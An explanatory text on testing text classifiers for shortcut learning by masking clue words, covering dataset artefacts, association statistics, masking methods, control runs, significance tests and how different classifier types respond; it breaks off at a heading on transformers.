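# Masking clue words to test text classifiers for shortcut learning

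## Clue words, dataset artefacts and shortcut learning

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "abusive" or "not abusive". Developers usually build one through training, in which a learning algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels on thousands of already labelled texts. They then score the program on a test set, a portion of the labelled texts held back from training.

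A classifier can score highly on that test by relying on the wrong words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell messages from an online discussion group about atheism from messages about Christianity. It labelled 94.0% of the test messages correctly, but the words driving its individual predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either position. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages belonged to the atheism class. The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each side of the question, and the same classifier labelled 57.3% of them correctly, where random guessing would give 50%. A second version, trained after they had removed many such words by hand, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test score would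 have favoured the version that worked less well on new material.

The label in this example records which group a message came from. The target concept is what the developer wants the label to stand for, here the subject of atheism or Christianity. "Posting" is a clue word: a word or phrase that goes with one label more often than chance in a dataset. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measure the strength of a clue word w for a label l as

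p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of texts containing w that carry the label l. For "Posting" and atheism it is 0.99. Some clue words belong to the target concept, as a slur does in a dataset of abuse. Others reflect a dataset artefact, a regularity that comes from the way people collected or labelled the texts. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the dataset but fails where the artefact is absent. Reliance, a more neutral term, is the degree to which a trained model's predictions depend on a given word, whether or not that dependence is legitimate. Masking tests hide the clue words and use the fall in score to estimate reliance.

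### How artefacts get into a dataset

The most obvious artefacts arise when each class comes from a different source. One widely used news corpus contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A keyword scan, which uses no trained model and predicts a label whenever a clue word appears, could therefore classify about 99.6% of this corpus correctly by looking for "Reuters", without any information about whether a story is true. A publisher's house style can be a subtler clue. *SoK* (2023), a review of misinformation detection, examined a neural classifier whose true training articles all came from Reuters. On modified articles from Reuters and The New York Times,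 its accuracy was about 50%, no better than random.

Labels can also come from where someone posted a text. Mental-health researchers often use Reddit, a site divided into topical forums, and count every post in the anxiety forum as an example of anxiety without any clinical assessment of the writer. People in such forums tend to name the condition. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, found "anxiety" or a close variant in 69.3% of the anxiety posts in one corpus, while the corresponding figures for the bipolar, suicide and depression forums ranged from 39.8% to 47.9%. Unlike "Posting" in the atheism example, the word is related to the target concept, since anxious people do write about anxiety. But an early-warning system is most useful to people who have not yet named their condition, and a classifier that depends on the name will tend to miss them.

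*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample would contain very little abuse to learn from. Dataset builders therefore search for words likely to accompany it. One popular Twitter dataset built this way contains many posts about women as football commentators, a subject that attracts sexist remarks, and "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among its four strongest clue words for abuse. In a dataset much closer to a random sample, the strongest clue words are swear words and insults. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the search-built dataset and ran it on 500 further tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labelled 70% of them abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and judged that at most 5% were. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022)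 likewise traces the link between keywords and labels in three abusive-language datasets to how their builders sampled posts.

Annotators who write the texts as well as label them introduce clue words of their own. The best-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. Given the premise, the hypothesis may be definitely true (entailment), definitely not true (contradiction), or possibly true (neutral). To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset, researchers showed paid online workers an image caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type.

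*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers fell into habits. One caption describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock; for neutral, that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family; and for contradiction, that she was not taking money for them. Across the dataset, dogs became "animals" and guitars became "instruments" in entailments, purpose clauses marked neutral hypotheses, and negation marked contradictions. Workers also often used "sleeping" for contradictions, because it contradicts almost any activity in a caption. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their worked example turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors" for the entailment and had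 puppies running "to catch a stick" for the neutral case.

### Guessing the inference from half the pair

If workers follow a formula when writing hypotheses, a program may be able to guess the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by training fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most frequent label (the majority baseline). On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied genres, fastText reached 53.9% on one test set and 52.3% on another, against baselines of about 35%.

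Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on ten datasets, using a neural network that received only the hypothesis. It clearly beat the majority baseline on six of them. On SNLI it scored 69.00%, against 34.28% for the baseline, and the largest relative gains came on the two datasets whose hypotheses people had been asked to write. Word counts help explain these results, since "Nobody" occurred 52 times in their SNLI count, every time in a contradiction.

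Single words did not fully explain the hypothesis-only network's success. In one dataset, made by replacing words with paraphrases, bad replacements had made some hypotheses ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled as entailed. In another dataset, about the roles that people and things play in events, the network scored 86.57% and beat the best published result. Some of that success came from ordinary knowledge of the world, since a sentence such as "Experts were sentient" is believable without a premise. A high score from half the input therefore shows that this half contains usable information, but researchers have to examine the examples to decide whether an artefact supplied it.

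A model with access to both sentences could in principle ignore the artefacts. To test whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had not. They then trained three leading inference models of the day in the usual way. The best of them scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI test sets the gap was wider, 87.6% against 64.1%. The hard-item scores are still far above the one-third expected from guessing, so the models had learned more than the workers' habits. The gap is not an exact measure of how much the models relied on artefacts, because items without a giveaway word may also be harder for other reasons.

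Pretrained networks have since replaced the models in those experiments, but the clue words remain in the data and newer networks still learn them. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small pretrained network called ELECTRA on SNLI hypotheses alone. The paper gives its accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table; both are above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The words it associated most strongly with contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". A version given both the premise and the hypothesis reached 89.3% on the standard test, but in a made-up example it labelled "A person is not sad" a contradiction when the correct answer was entailment. The network has 14 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so the result is better evidence about SNLI than about the largest current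 models.

### Three families of classifier and how to score them

A bag-of-words classifier receives only which words occur in a text and how often. It discards word order, except within short phrases that the developer may choose to count as units. Training usually gives each word one weight per label, and the classifier makes its prediction by adding up the weights of the words present. Verma used such models because anyone can read the weight of each word.

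An embedding classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Words with similar uses, such as "film" and "movie", have similar vectors. The classifier combines the vectors of all the words in a text, typically by averaging them, and predicts the label from the result. Each word's vector is fixed, so "not" contributes the same numbers wherever it appears.

Transformer classifiers such as BERT and ELECTRA represent each word in a way that depends on the words around it. Developers first train the network on a large body of general text, then adjust it on the labelled dataset, which is called fine-tuning. A classifier that is sensitive to context can still learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on one dataset of arguments in which BERT could do better than chance at picking the correct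 line of argument just by detecting "not".

Accuracy is the easiest score to understand, but it misleads when one label is rare. In the near-random Twitter sample that Wiegand and colleagues examined, 14.1% of posts are abusive. A program that always answers "not abusive" is right 85.9% of the time and finds no abuse at all. Researchers therefore often report F1, which concerns one label at a time and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the texts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the texts deserving the label that receive it:

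F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a dataset has 160 abusive posts and a classifier flags 100 posts, of which 80 are abusive. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. With two equally common labels, a majority baseline that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 0.5 but a macro-F1 of only 0.33.

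The choice of measure can change which model scores higher. In Huynh and Pham's comparison on unmodified Reddit posts, a BERT model with extra pretraining on mental-health text scored higher than ordinary BERT on anxiety F1 (0.831 to 0.824) but lower on macro-F1 (0.755 to 0.763). GPT-5.6-luna, a commercial language model used without any training on the corpus, had an anxiety F1 of 0.806 but the lowest macro-F1 of the six models, 0.667. Its output matched none of the four permitted labels on 15.1% of posts, and the researchers counted these as errors.

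### Why a test set from the same source hides a shortcut

None of these measures can separate a shortcut from the intended rule if the test texts share the training texts' artefacts. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. In their account, most possible rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts work on both, but only the intended rule also works on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training data.

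Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the same layout could not have shown which rule the network was using.

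The same reasoning applies to "Posting". Developers commonly set aside a random part of the collection as a test set, so the word is about as frequent in the test messages as in the training messages and goes with atheism about as often. Write P for the distribution from which both parts come. The expected test accuracy of any rule r is the probability, under P, that r(x) = y for a text x with label y. This probability does not depend on why the rule is right, and a larger test set only estimates it more precisely. Training does not take the reason into account either. As Verma argues for the news corpus, nothing in a procedure that only minimises errors favours content that bears on truth over a publisher's style, if the style is easier to extract. Neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind removes the problem.

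Classifiers often score much lower on data from outside their training dataset. Du, He and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* that BERT's accuracy drops by more than 20% on out-of-distribution language tests. Wiegand and colleagues' classifier for the football-heavy Twitter dataset had a macro-F1 of 0.805 on held-out posts from that dataset and between 0.530 and 0.617 on five other abuse datasets. By contrast, a classifier trained on a large set of Wikipedia comments not gathered by keyword scored 0.882 on its own dataset and 0.858 on the near-random Twitter sample. When Verma tested three models trained on the Reuters corpus on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political claims, none beat the majority baseline. The change from whole articles to short claims may explain part of that failure.

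Tests of this kind also need a second dataset with the same target concept, and for many specialised forms of abuse only one exists. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that researchers with only one dataset start by computing which of its words correlate most strongly with each label.

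## How a masking test is run

A masking test starts with computing those correlations. The researcher then hides the strongest clue words in a copy of the test texts, runs the same trained classifier on the original and masked versions, and compares the two scores. Hiding almost any words can damage a text, so a lower score means little until the researcher has also hidden other words for comparison and checked that chance does not explain the difference.

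Suppose the task is to recognise counterfactual statements in product reviews. These statements describe events that did not or cannot take place, as in "I wish the strap was longer". O'Neill, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2021), in *I Wish I Would Have Loved This One, But I Didn't*, built a real dataset for this task from Amazon reviews, but the numbers here are invented. Of 1,000 sentences, 500 are counterfactual and form the positive class. "I wish" occurs in 200 sentences, 160 of them positive.

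| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "I wish" | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Does not contain it | 340 | 460 | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A keyword scan that labels a sentence "positive" whenever it contains "I wish" is correct on 160 + 460 = 620 sentences, an accuracy of 62% against a majority baseline of 50%. The example uses the same sentences for counting words and scoring the classifier, but in a real test the researcher should count words in the training texts and score the classifier on separate test texts. Otherwise the list will include words that are linked to a label only by chance in the test set.

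### Measuring how strongly a word goes with a label

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a label l occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, l) = log₂ [ p(w, l) / (p(w) × p(l)) ].

For "I wish" and the positive class, this is log₂ [0.16 / (0.2 × 0.5)] = log₂ 1.6, or 0.68 bits. Zero would mean no association. For any one label, PMI ranks words in the same order as the share p(l | w), so it also overrates rare words. A word that occurs in only one sentence, a positive one, has a PMI of log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit and ranks above "I wish". Gururangan and colleagues reduced this problem by adding 100 to the counts before calculating PMI, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero.

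The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the word in a positive text with the odds of finding it in a negative one. If a and b are the numbers of positive texts with and without the word, and c and d are the corresponding numbers of negative texts, then

OR = (a / b) / (c / d).

For "I wish" this ratio is (160 / 340) / (40 / 460) = 5.4, where 1 would mean no association. It is infinite for a word that never occurs in negative texts, so researchers often add a small number such as 0.5 to every count.

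That repair still leaves obscure words near the top. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared the two parties' language in US Senate speeches about abortion and found this problem. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, which makes sense, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences helped little, because the words just above the cut-off then took the top places. Dividing the log odds ratio by its standard error worked better. The squared standard error is roughly 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, so it is large when any count is small. "I wish" then scores 1.69 / 0.19 = 8.9, while the word seen in one positive sentence scores about 0.7 after 0.5 is added to each count.

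Monroe and colleagues counted every use of a word, whereas the worked example counts the sentences that contain it, so a word that a reviewer repeats five times in one sentence counts once. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses the same kind of count to find words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, partly because this count depends less on document length.

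Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a simpler z-statistic for one word and one label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. For "I wish", z = (0.8 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 200) = 8.5. For the word seen once, z is 1. SNLI has three balanced labels, so p₀ is one third. If the labels are unbalanced, p₀ can be the label's share of the whole dataset, as in *CKBP v2* (2023), a benchmark of commonsense facts.

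The choice between PMI and z affects which words the test masks. On SNLI, the two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to". They tilt only slightly towards that label, but they occur so often that chance is a poor explanation. PMI would rank them far below rare words with a more extreme split. None of these formulas shows whether a word belongs to the target concept. For example, "I wish" is an ordinary way to express a counterfactual, but its score would be the same if it had entered the data through careless collection.

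### Correcting for thousands of candidates

In a vocabulary of thousands of words, some will be associated with a label by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI at a significance level of 0.01. Even if no word had a real association with a given label, about 280 would have passed. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a word needed a z-score of about 5 to pass.

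With two equally common labels, a word that occurs 200 times passes that threshold when about 68% of its occurrences carry one label. A word that occurs 10,000 times needs 52.5%. Under this formula, a word that occurs 20 times cannot pass even if all 20 occurrences carry the same label. *CKBP v2* applies the same correction to 3,852 words and leaves out words that occur fewer than 20 times.

Clues can also be phrases, which add many more candidates, or looser patterns. *GrASP* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen et al., 2021) describes a program that searches for patterns of words, parts of speech and broader categories of meaning. It ranks each pattern by information gain, which is how much a match reduces uncertainty about the label. In a sample of SNLI entailments and contradictions, the program found that a noun followed by a form of "be" and then a word such as "outside" or "outdoors" indicated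 entailment 97% of the time. A list of single words would have counted "outside" and "outdoors" separately and would not have shown that they occur in the same position in the sentence.

### Ranking words by their influence on the model

Association scores describe the dataset, but a trained classifier may ignore some strongly associated words. The learned weights of a bag-of-words classifier rank words more directly, although two clue words that usually appear together may share the weight, making each look less important than the pair. A transformer has no single weight per word, so researchers compute attributions, which estimate how much each word contributed to a particular prediction.

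In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) rank words by importance using integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up how the model's output responds as the input changes from a blank baseline to the actual text. They replace the least important word with [MASK], then the next, until the predicted label changes. The words still visible just before the change form a candidate pattern, such as "don't" and "like" for a negative review. This procedure can find word combinations that no one thought to look for.

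Using attributions to choose which words to mask makes the masking test partly circular. Attribution selects words whose removal is already expected to change the classifier's output, so a drop in performance after masking them confirms that the attributions were reasonable but shows less about the dataset. Association scores avoid this problem because they are computed without the classifier, so a drop after masking gives new information about the classifier. Researchers who use attributions can at least compute them on texts that are not in the final test.

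### Comparing clue words across datasets

A second dataset for the same task can help to identify words tied to one source. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, apply one sentiment classifier to two collections, for example film reviews and restaurant reviews. They score each word by attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from different words, and lower the scores of rare words. After rescaling the scores in each collection to run from 0 to 1, they compute the difference

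D(w) = I_A(w) − I_B(w),

where I_A and I_B are the word's scores in the two collections. "Good" should matter in both and get a small difference. "Spielberg" may matter only in film reviews and get a large one.

A word can be specific to one collection and still be a sound reason for a prediction, as "delicious" is for calling a restaurant review positive. Wang and colleagues therefore replace each candidate word with words of similar meaning and measure how far accuracy falls. In one negative kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction positive, although the complaint was the same. They then drop candidates whose replacement makes little difference.

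Wang and colleagues asked paid annotators whether each listed word determined the sentiment of its sentences, and counted it as a shortcut if it did not. Among the top 50 words for film reviews, 2% were shortcuts when the ranking used attention alone, 4% after the comparison between datasets and 32% after the replacement check. For restaurant reviews, the figures were 18%, 30% and 56%. Both added steps raised the share of shortcuts, but on these two datasets someone would still have to check the list.

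Masking a listed word may also have little effect on the score. In kitchen reviews containing the words that annotators had confirmed as shortcuts, mostly brands and utensils, the classifier's accuracy was 99.15% with the words visible and 99.21% with them masked. Such high accuracy suggests that other words in these reviews were enough to indicate the sentiment.

Haraguchi and colleagues argue that a word can be useful in several datasets and still mislead a classifier. "Good" is informative almost everywhere, but a classifier that relies on that word alone will misread "This movie is not good". They therefore keep every pattern and check whether it works on the original data but fails out-of-distribution. They took a classifier trained on the sentiment of tweets and ran it on Amazon reviews. It labelled 97.5% of the reviews containing "worst" as negative, and its F1 on those reviews was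 25.4 points below its F1 on all the reviews. Many neutral reviews contained both praise and criticism, and the model appeared to respond to only one of them. Part of the gap may come from the mix of labels, since reviews containing "worst" are unlikely to be evenly spread across the three classes.

Researchers can reverse the comparison to find general markers. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) computes each word's log-odds z-score separately on two benchmarks and ranks words by the lower score, so a word must be distinctive in both to rank highly. Ranking clue words this way would favour those that express the target concept over those that come from one source.

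### Five ways to hide a clue word

After listing the clue words, the researcher must choose what to put in their place. The table shows five options applied to one sentence, supposing that "I know" is a clue for the negative class.

| Method | "I wish the strap was longer" becomes |
|---|---|
| Deletion | the strap was longer |
| [MASK] | [MASK] [MASK] the strap was longer |
| Unknown-word token | (unknown) (unknown) the strap was longer |
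| Generic substitute | I think the strap was longer |
| Swap with another class's clue word | I know the strap was longer |

Deleting the clue word works with every kind of classifier, but it shortens the text and can put words next to each other that were originally apart. Replacing the word with [MASK] keeps the length and word order. Transformers such as BERT learn to guess the word behind this token during pretraining, but they do not normally see it while learning to classify. An unknown-word token, which stands for any word outside a system's vocabulary, suits many embedding classifiers. A generic substitute gives a fluent sentence but adds its own meaning.

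Swapping a clue removes it and also adds evidence for the other label. Suppose a bag-of-words classifier gives "I wish" a weight of 2 towards the positive class and "I know" a weight of −1.5. Deleting "I wish" lowers the sentence's score by 2, while replacing it with "I know" lowers the score by 3.5. Researchers should therefore report swaps separately from masking. Swaps also produce many absurd sentences, so instead of replacing high-z words with low-z ones, Gardner and colleagues gave the model single words with no other text. For SNLI, 50 high-z words raised the average probability of their label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points compared with 50 low-z words. This suggests the model had learned the associations, but it shows less about how the model treats those words inside a sentence.

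Masking can also change the correct label, as the last two rows of the table show. "I think the strap was longer" is not counterfactual, but the test normally still counts the original label, "positive", as the right answer. When a clue word is part of the target concept, even a careful human reader would therefore give some "wrong" answers after masking.

Some methods lower accuracy more than others even when the hidden words are the same. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on SNLI and on film reviews. They then hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of each text in several ways. Accuracy fell least with [MASK] and with attention masking, which leaves a word in the input but stops the network from using it. On film reviews, replacing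 the words' vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than [MASK] did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than attention masking did. A typical clue-word test hides far fewer words, so the differences there are probably smaller, but they could still be large enough to mistake for reliance on the clue words.

There is no agreement on which method is best. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) rejects [MASK] because classifiers are never trained on it. It instead averages the model's predictions over many plausible replacement words, and reports that this identifies important words more accurately than zero vectors or an unknown-word token. But in the experiments by Hase and colleagues, such averaging regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did. The first result concerns how well important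 words are ranked, while the second concerns how well a model performs when random words are removed. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and [MASK]. A clue-word test is more informative if it shows the result for each method, since a drop that appears only after deletion may have little to do with the clue.

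### Scoring the original and masked texts

The classifier stays fixed between the two runs. In the worked example, masking "I wish" turns 70 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. This net loss of 50 right answers lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, whatever the starting accuracy.

All these changes occur in the 200 sentences that contain the phrase, because the other 800 are identical in both runs. Within those 200, accuracy falls by 25 points. Masking a phrase that occurs in 20% of texts can change overall accuracy by at most 20 points, and real clue words are often much rarer. The five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI each occurred in at most 3.2% of contradiction hypotheses. A model could rely completely on such a word and show almost no change in overall accuracy when the word was masked.

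The net fall also hides part of what happened. With only two labels, every answer that changes between right and wrong is a change of prediction, so 90 of the 200 predictions changed. The 20 corrections are what one would expect if the classifier had been calling some negative sentences positive because they contained "I wish". A still finer measure is the drop in the probability that the model gives to its original prediction,

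Δ = f(x)_ŷ − f(x′)_ŷ,

where x is the original text, x′ is the masked text and ŷ is the label predicted for x. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, accuracy does not change, but Δ records a large effect.

When a language model replies in free text, the program that reads its answers can introduce errors. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, a benchmark of court decisions, found that masking made one model more likely to answer with a paragraph instead of the required single label, which accounted for part of its apparent drop in performance.

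### Masking during training as well

Masking only the test texts measures how much a trained model relies on the clue words. The researcher can also mask the training texts and train a new model to find out whether the task can be learned without those words. If performance fell sharply in the first test but not in the second, that would mean the original model used the clue words even though other evidence was available.

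Wang and colleagues' experiment on telling surgeons from physicians by their biographies comes close to this pattern. The dataset contained few female surgeons and few male physicians, so words such as "she" and "his" were clues to the occupation. Overall accuracy was 97.46% without masking, 94.84% when the researchers masked shortcut words only at test time, and 97.34% when they masked them in training too.

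Masking the training data can also preserve the clue by accident. If [MASK] replaces every "I wish" in the worked example and nothing else, the token occurs in 160 positive and 40 negative sentences. It then has the same association with the label as the phrase had, and a new model can learn it just as easily. Deleting the phrase avoids this, as does masking enough other words in both classes to make the token uninformative. Discarding whole texts can create a new clue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, so a model could learn to associate it with them.

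### Control runs

The random-masking control hides the same number of words in the same texts, but chooses them at random. In the example, it turns 30 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, a net loss of 10 answers, or 5 points, across the 200 sentences. Hiding "I wish" lowers accuracy by 25 points, about 20 more than hiding two random words. Several random draws give a steadier estimate than one, since a single draw may hide important words.

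Random positions often contain words such as "the", which are of little use for predicting any label. A stricter control hides words that have about the same frequency and grammatical type as the clue but no association with a label. Here that might be a phrase such as "I think", if it occurred in about 200 sentences and about 100 of them were positive. If hiding "I think" lowered accuracy as much as hiding "I wish", damage to the sentences would explain the fall better than reliance on the clue.

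Before trusting the masked score, the researcher should also confirm that the mask worked. With "I wish" gone, the keyword scan finds nothing, labels every text "negative" and drops from 62% to the majority baseline of 50%. A scan for only the exact phrase the mask removed will always pass this check, so the scan should also cover variants such as "I wished" and "wishing". Ovcharov ran this kind of check on six legal tasks, and the scan's score fell to about the majority baseline or lower on all of them.

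Testers can also score the classifier on unaltered texts that lack the clue, here the 800 sentences without "I wish". Poor results would support the evidence from masking. But the mix of labels is different. Always answering "negative" is right for 57.5% of these 800 sentences, while always answering "positive" is right for 80% of the 200 that contain the phrase. Separate accuracies for each label, or macro-F1, therefore make a fairer comparison than overall accuracy. As with the hard SNLI items, difficulty may also differ, so this control can supplement masking but not replace it.

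The 40 negative sentences that contain "I wish" are especially useful because a classifier that treats the phrase as decisive will get them wrong and should improve on them when the phrase is masked.

### Testing whether the fall exceeds chance

Both runs use the same sentences, so the significance test should compare the answers in pairs. McNemar's test ignores sentences on which the classifier was right both times or wrong both times. If b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

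χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If masking has no net effect on accuracy, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Masking "I wish" gives (70 − 20)² / 90 = 27.8, a value that would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. Random masking gives (30 − 20)² / 50 = 2.0, which is well within the range of chance. When few answers change, an exact version of the test calculates the probability directly, treating changes in one direction like heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

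The two falls need a direct comparison, because the difference between them may not be significant even if only one of them is. The best test applies McNemar's formula to the clue-masked and random-masked answers. This requires the individual predictions, but the totals allow a rough check. The standard error of each net change is about the square root of the number of changed answers, or 9.5 for clue masking and 7.1 for random masking. The standard error of the difference is at most their sum, 16.6, so the gap of 40 answers is at least 2.4 standard errors. The effect of random masking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall under clue masking.

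Studies that test several models or tasks need another correction. Ovcharov made 54 comparisons and used Holm's procedure, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. At a significance level of 0.05, the smallest has to be below 0.05 / 54, the next below 0.05 / 53, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. Holm's procedure gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's correction and misses fewer real effects.

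McNemar's test applies to counts of right answers, so it does not suit F1. A common alternative is the bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly draws texts at random from the test set, with replacement, and recomputes the fall in score each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original figure is. Repeating the test on several trained copies of the classifier is also useful, because copies that start from different random settings can differ in how much they rely on a clue word. Hase and colleagues resampled both the texts and their ten trained copies, so they could draw conclusions about a type of model instead of a single trained one.

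## How three kinds of classifier respond to a missing word

Two classifiers can lose the same amount of accuracy when a clue word is missing, even though one relied on it much more than the other. This is partly because a missing word changes the calculated score differently in a bag-of-words classifier, an embedding classifier and a transformer.

### Bag-of-words classifiers

A linear bag-of-words classifier with two labels computes a score

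s = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs, wᵢ is its learned weight and b is a constant called the bias term. The logistic function turns this score into a probability for the positive label:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The classifier predicts "positive" when the score is above zero, which gives a probability above 0.5. Deleting a word that occurs once lowers the score by the word's weight. If the score is 1.0 and the clue word has a weight of 1.5, the score falls to −0.5 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.38, so the prediction changes. In a text with a score of 4.0, deleting the same word lowers the probability only from 0.98 to 0.92, and the prediction stays the same. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on both the word's weight and how much other evidence the texts contain.

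If the [MASK] token never occurred in training, the classifier has no weight for it, so replacing the word with [MASK] has the same effect as deleting it. If the classifier also counts pairs of adjacent words, deleting a word changes which pairs contribute to the sum. For example, deleting "wish" from "I wish the strap was longer" removes the pairs "I wish" and "wish the" and creates "I the".

Many bag-of-words classifiers use TF-IDF values instead of raw counts. TF-IDF multiplies a word's count by a factor that is larger for words that occur in few texts. Software usually then normalises the values, dividing each one by the square root of the sum of their squares so that long and short texts are comparable. Deleting a word makes this divisor smaller, which raises the values of all the remaining words. If the clue word's normalised value was u, the others grow by a factor of 1 / √(1 − u²).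 Suppose u is 0.6, the clue word contributes 1.5 to the score, the other words together contribute −0.5, and there is no bias term. Deletion removes the 1.5 and multiplies the −0.5 by 1.25, so the score falls from 1.0 to −0.625 and the probability falls to 0.35. The adjustment is largest for rare words, which have the highest TF-IDF values.

### Embedding classifiers

Some embedding classifiers, such as the deep averaging network described in the survey *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020), pass the average of the word vectors through further layers before predicting a label. In the simplest design, a single linear layer follows the average. *Classifying Unordered Feature Sets with Convolutional Deep Averaging Networks* (2017) shows that applying a linear layer to an average gives the same result as applying it to each vector and then averaging. Each word therefore has a fixed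 contribution, and without a bias term the score is the mean of these contributions.

Let n be the number of words, m their mean contribution and a the contribution of the clue word. The contributions add up to nm, so after deletion the mean is (nm − a) / (n − 1). The score changes by

(nm − a) / (n − 1) − m = (m − a) / (n − 1).

With n = 10, a = 6 and m = 1, the score changes by −5/9, from 1.0 to 0.44, and the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.61. The prediction stays the same even though the clue word supplied 6 of the 10 points in the total.

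The size of the fall also depends on text length. In a text of 100 words with the same a and m, the score would fall by only 0.05, whereas in a raw-count model the fall does not depend on length. Deleting a word can raise the score even if the word counted towards the positive label. For example, if the mean contribution is 1, removing a word with a contribution of 0.5 raises the mean. A random-masking control can therefore increase the classifier's confidence. If the tester replaces the word with an unknown-word token of contribution t instead of deleting it, the number of words stays the same and the score changes by (t − a) / n. In a deep averaging network, the same reasoning gives the exact change in the average vector, but later layers can enlarge or shrink its effect on the score.

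Near-synonyms can preserve much of the signal when a clue word is masked. "Wished" and "hoped" have similar vectors, so the classifier gives them similar contributions even if one of them was rare in the training data. A bag-of-words classifier has to learn a separate weight for each. Suppose the ten-word text also contains a near-synonym of the clue word with a contribution of 5. The other eight words then add up to −1, and only the near-synonym keeps the prediction positive after the clue word is deleted. Deleting both would lower the probability to 0.47. A test that masks only the clue word would miss most of the classifier's reliance on words with similar meanings.

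### Transformers and the words around the gap

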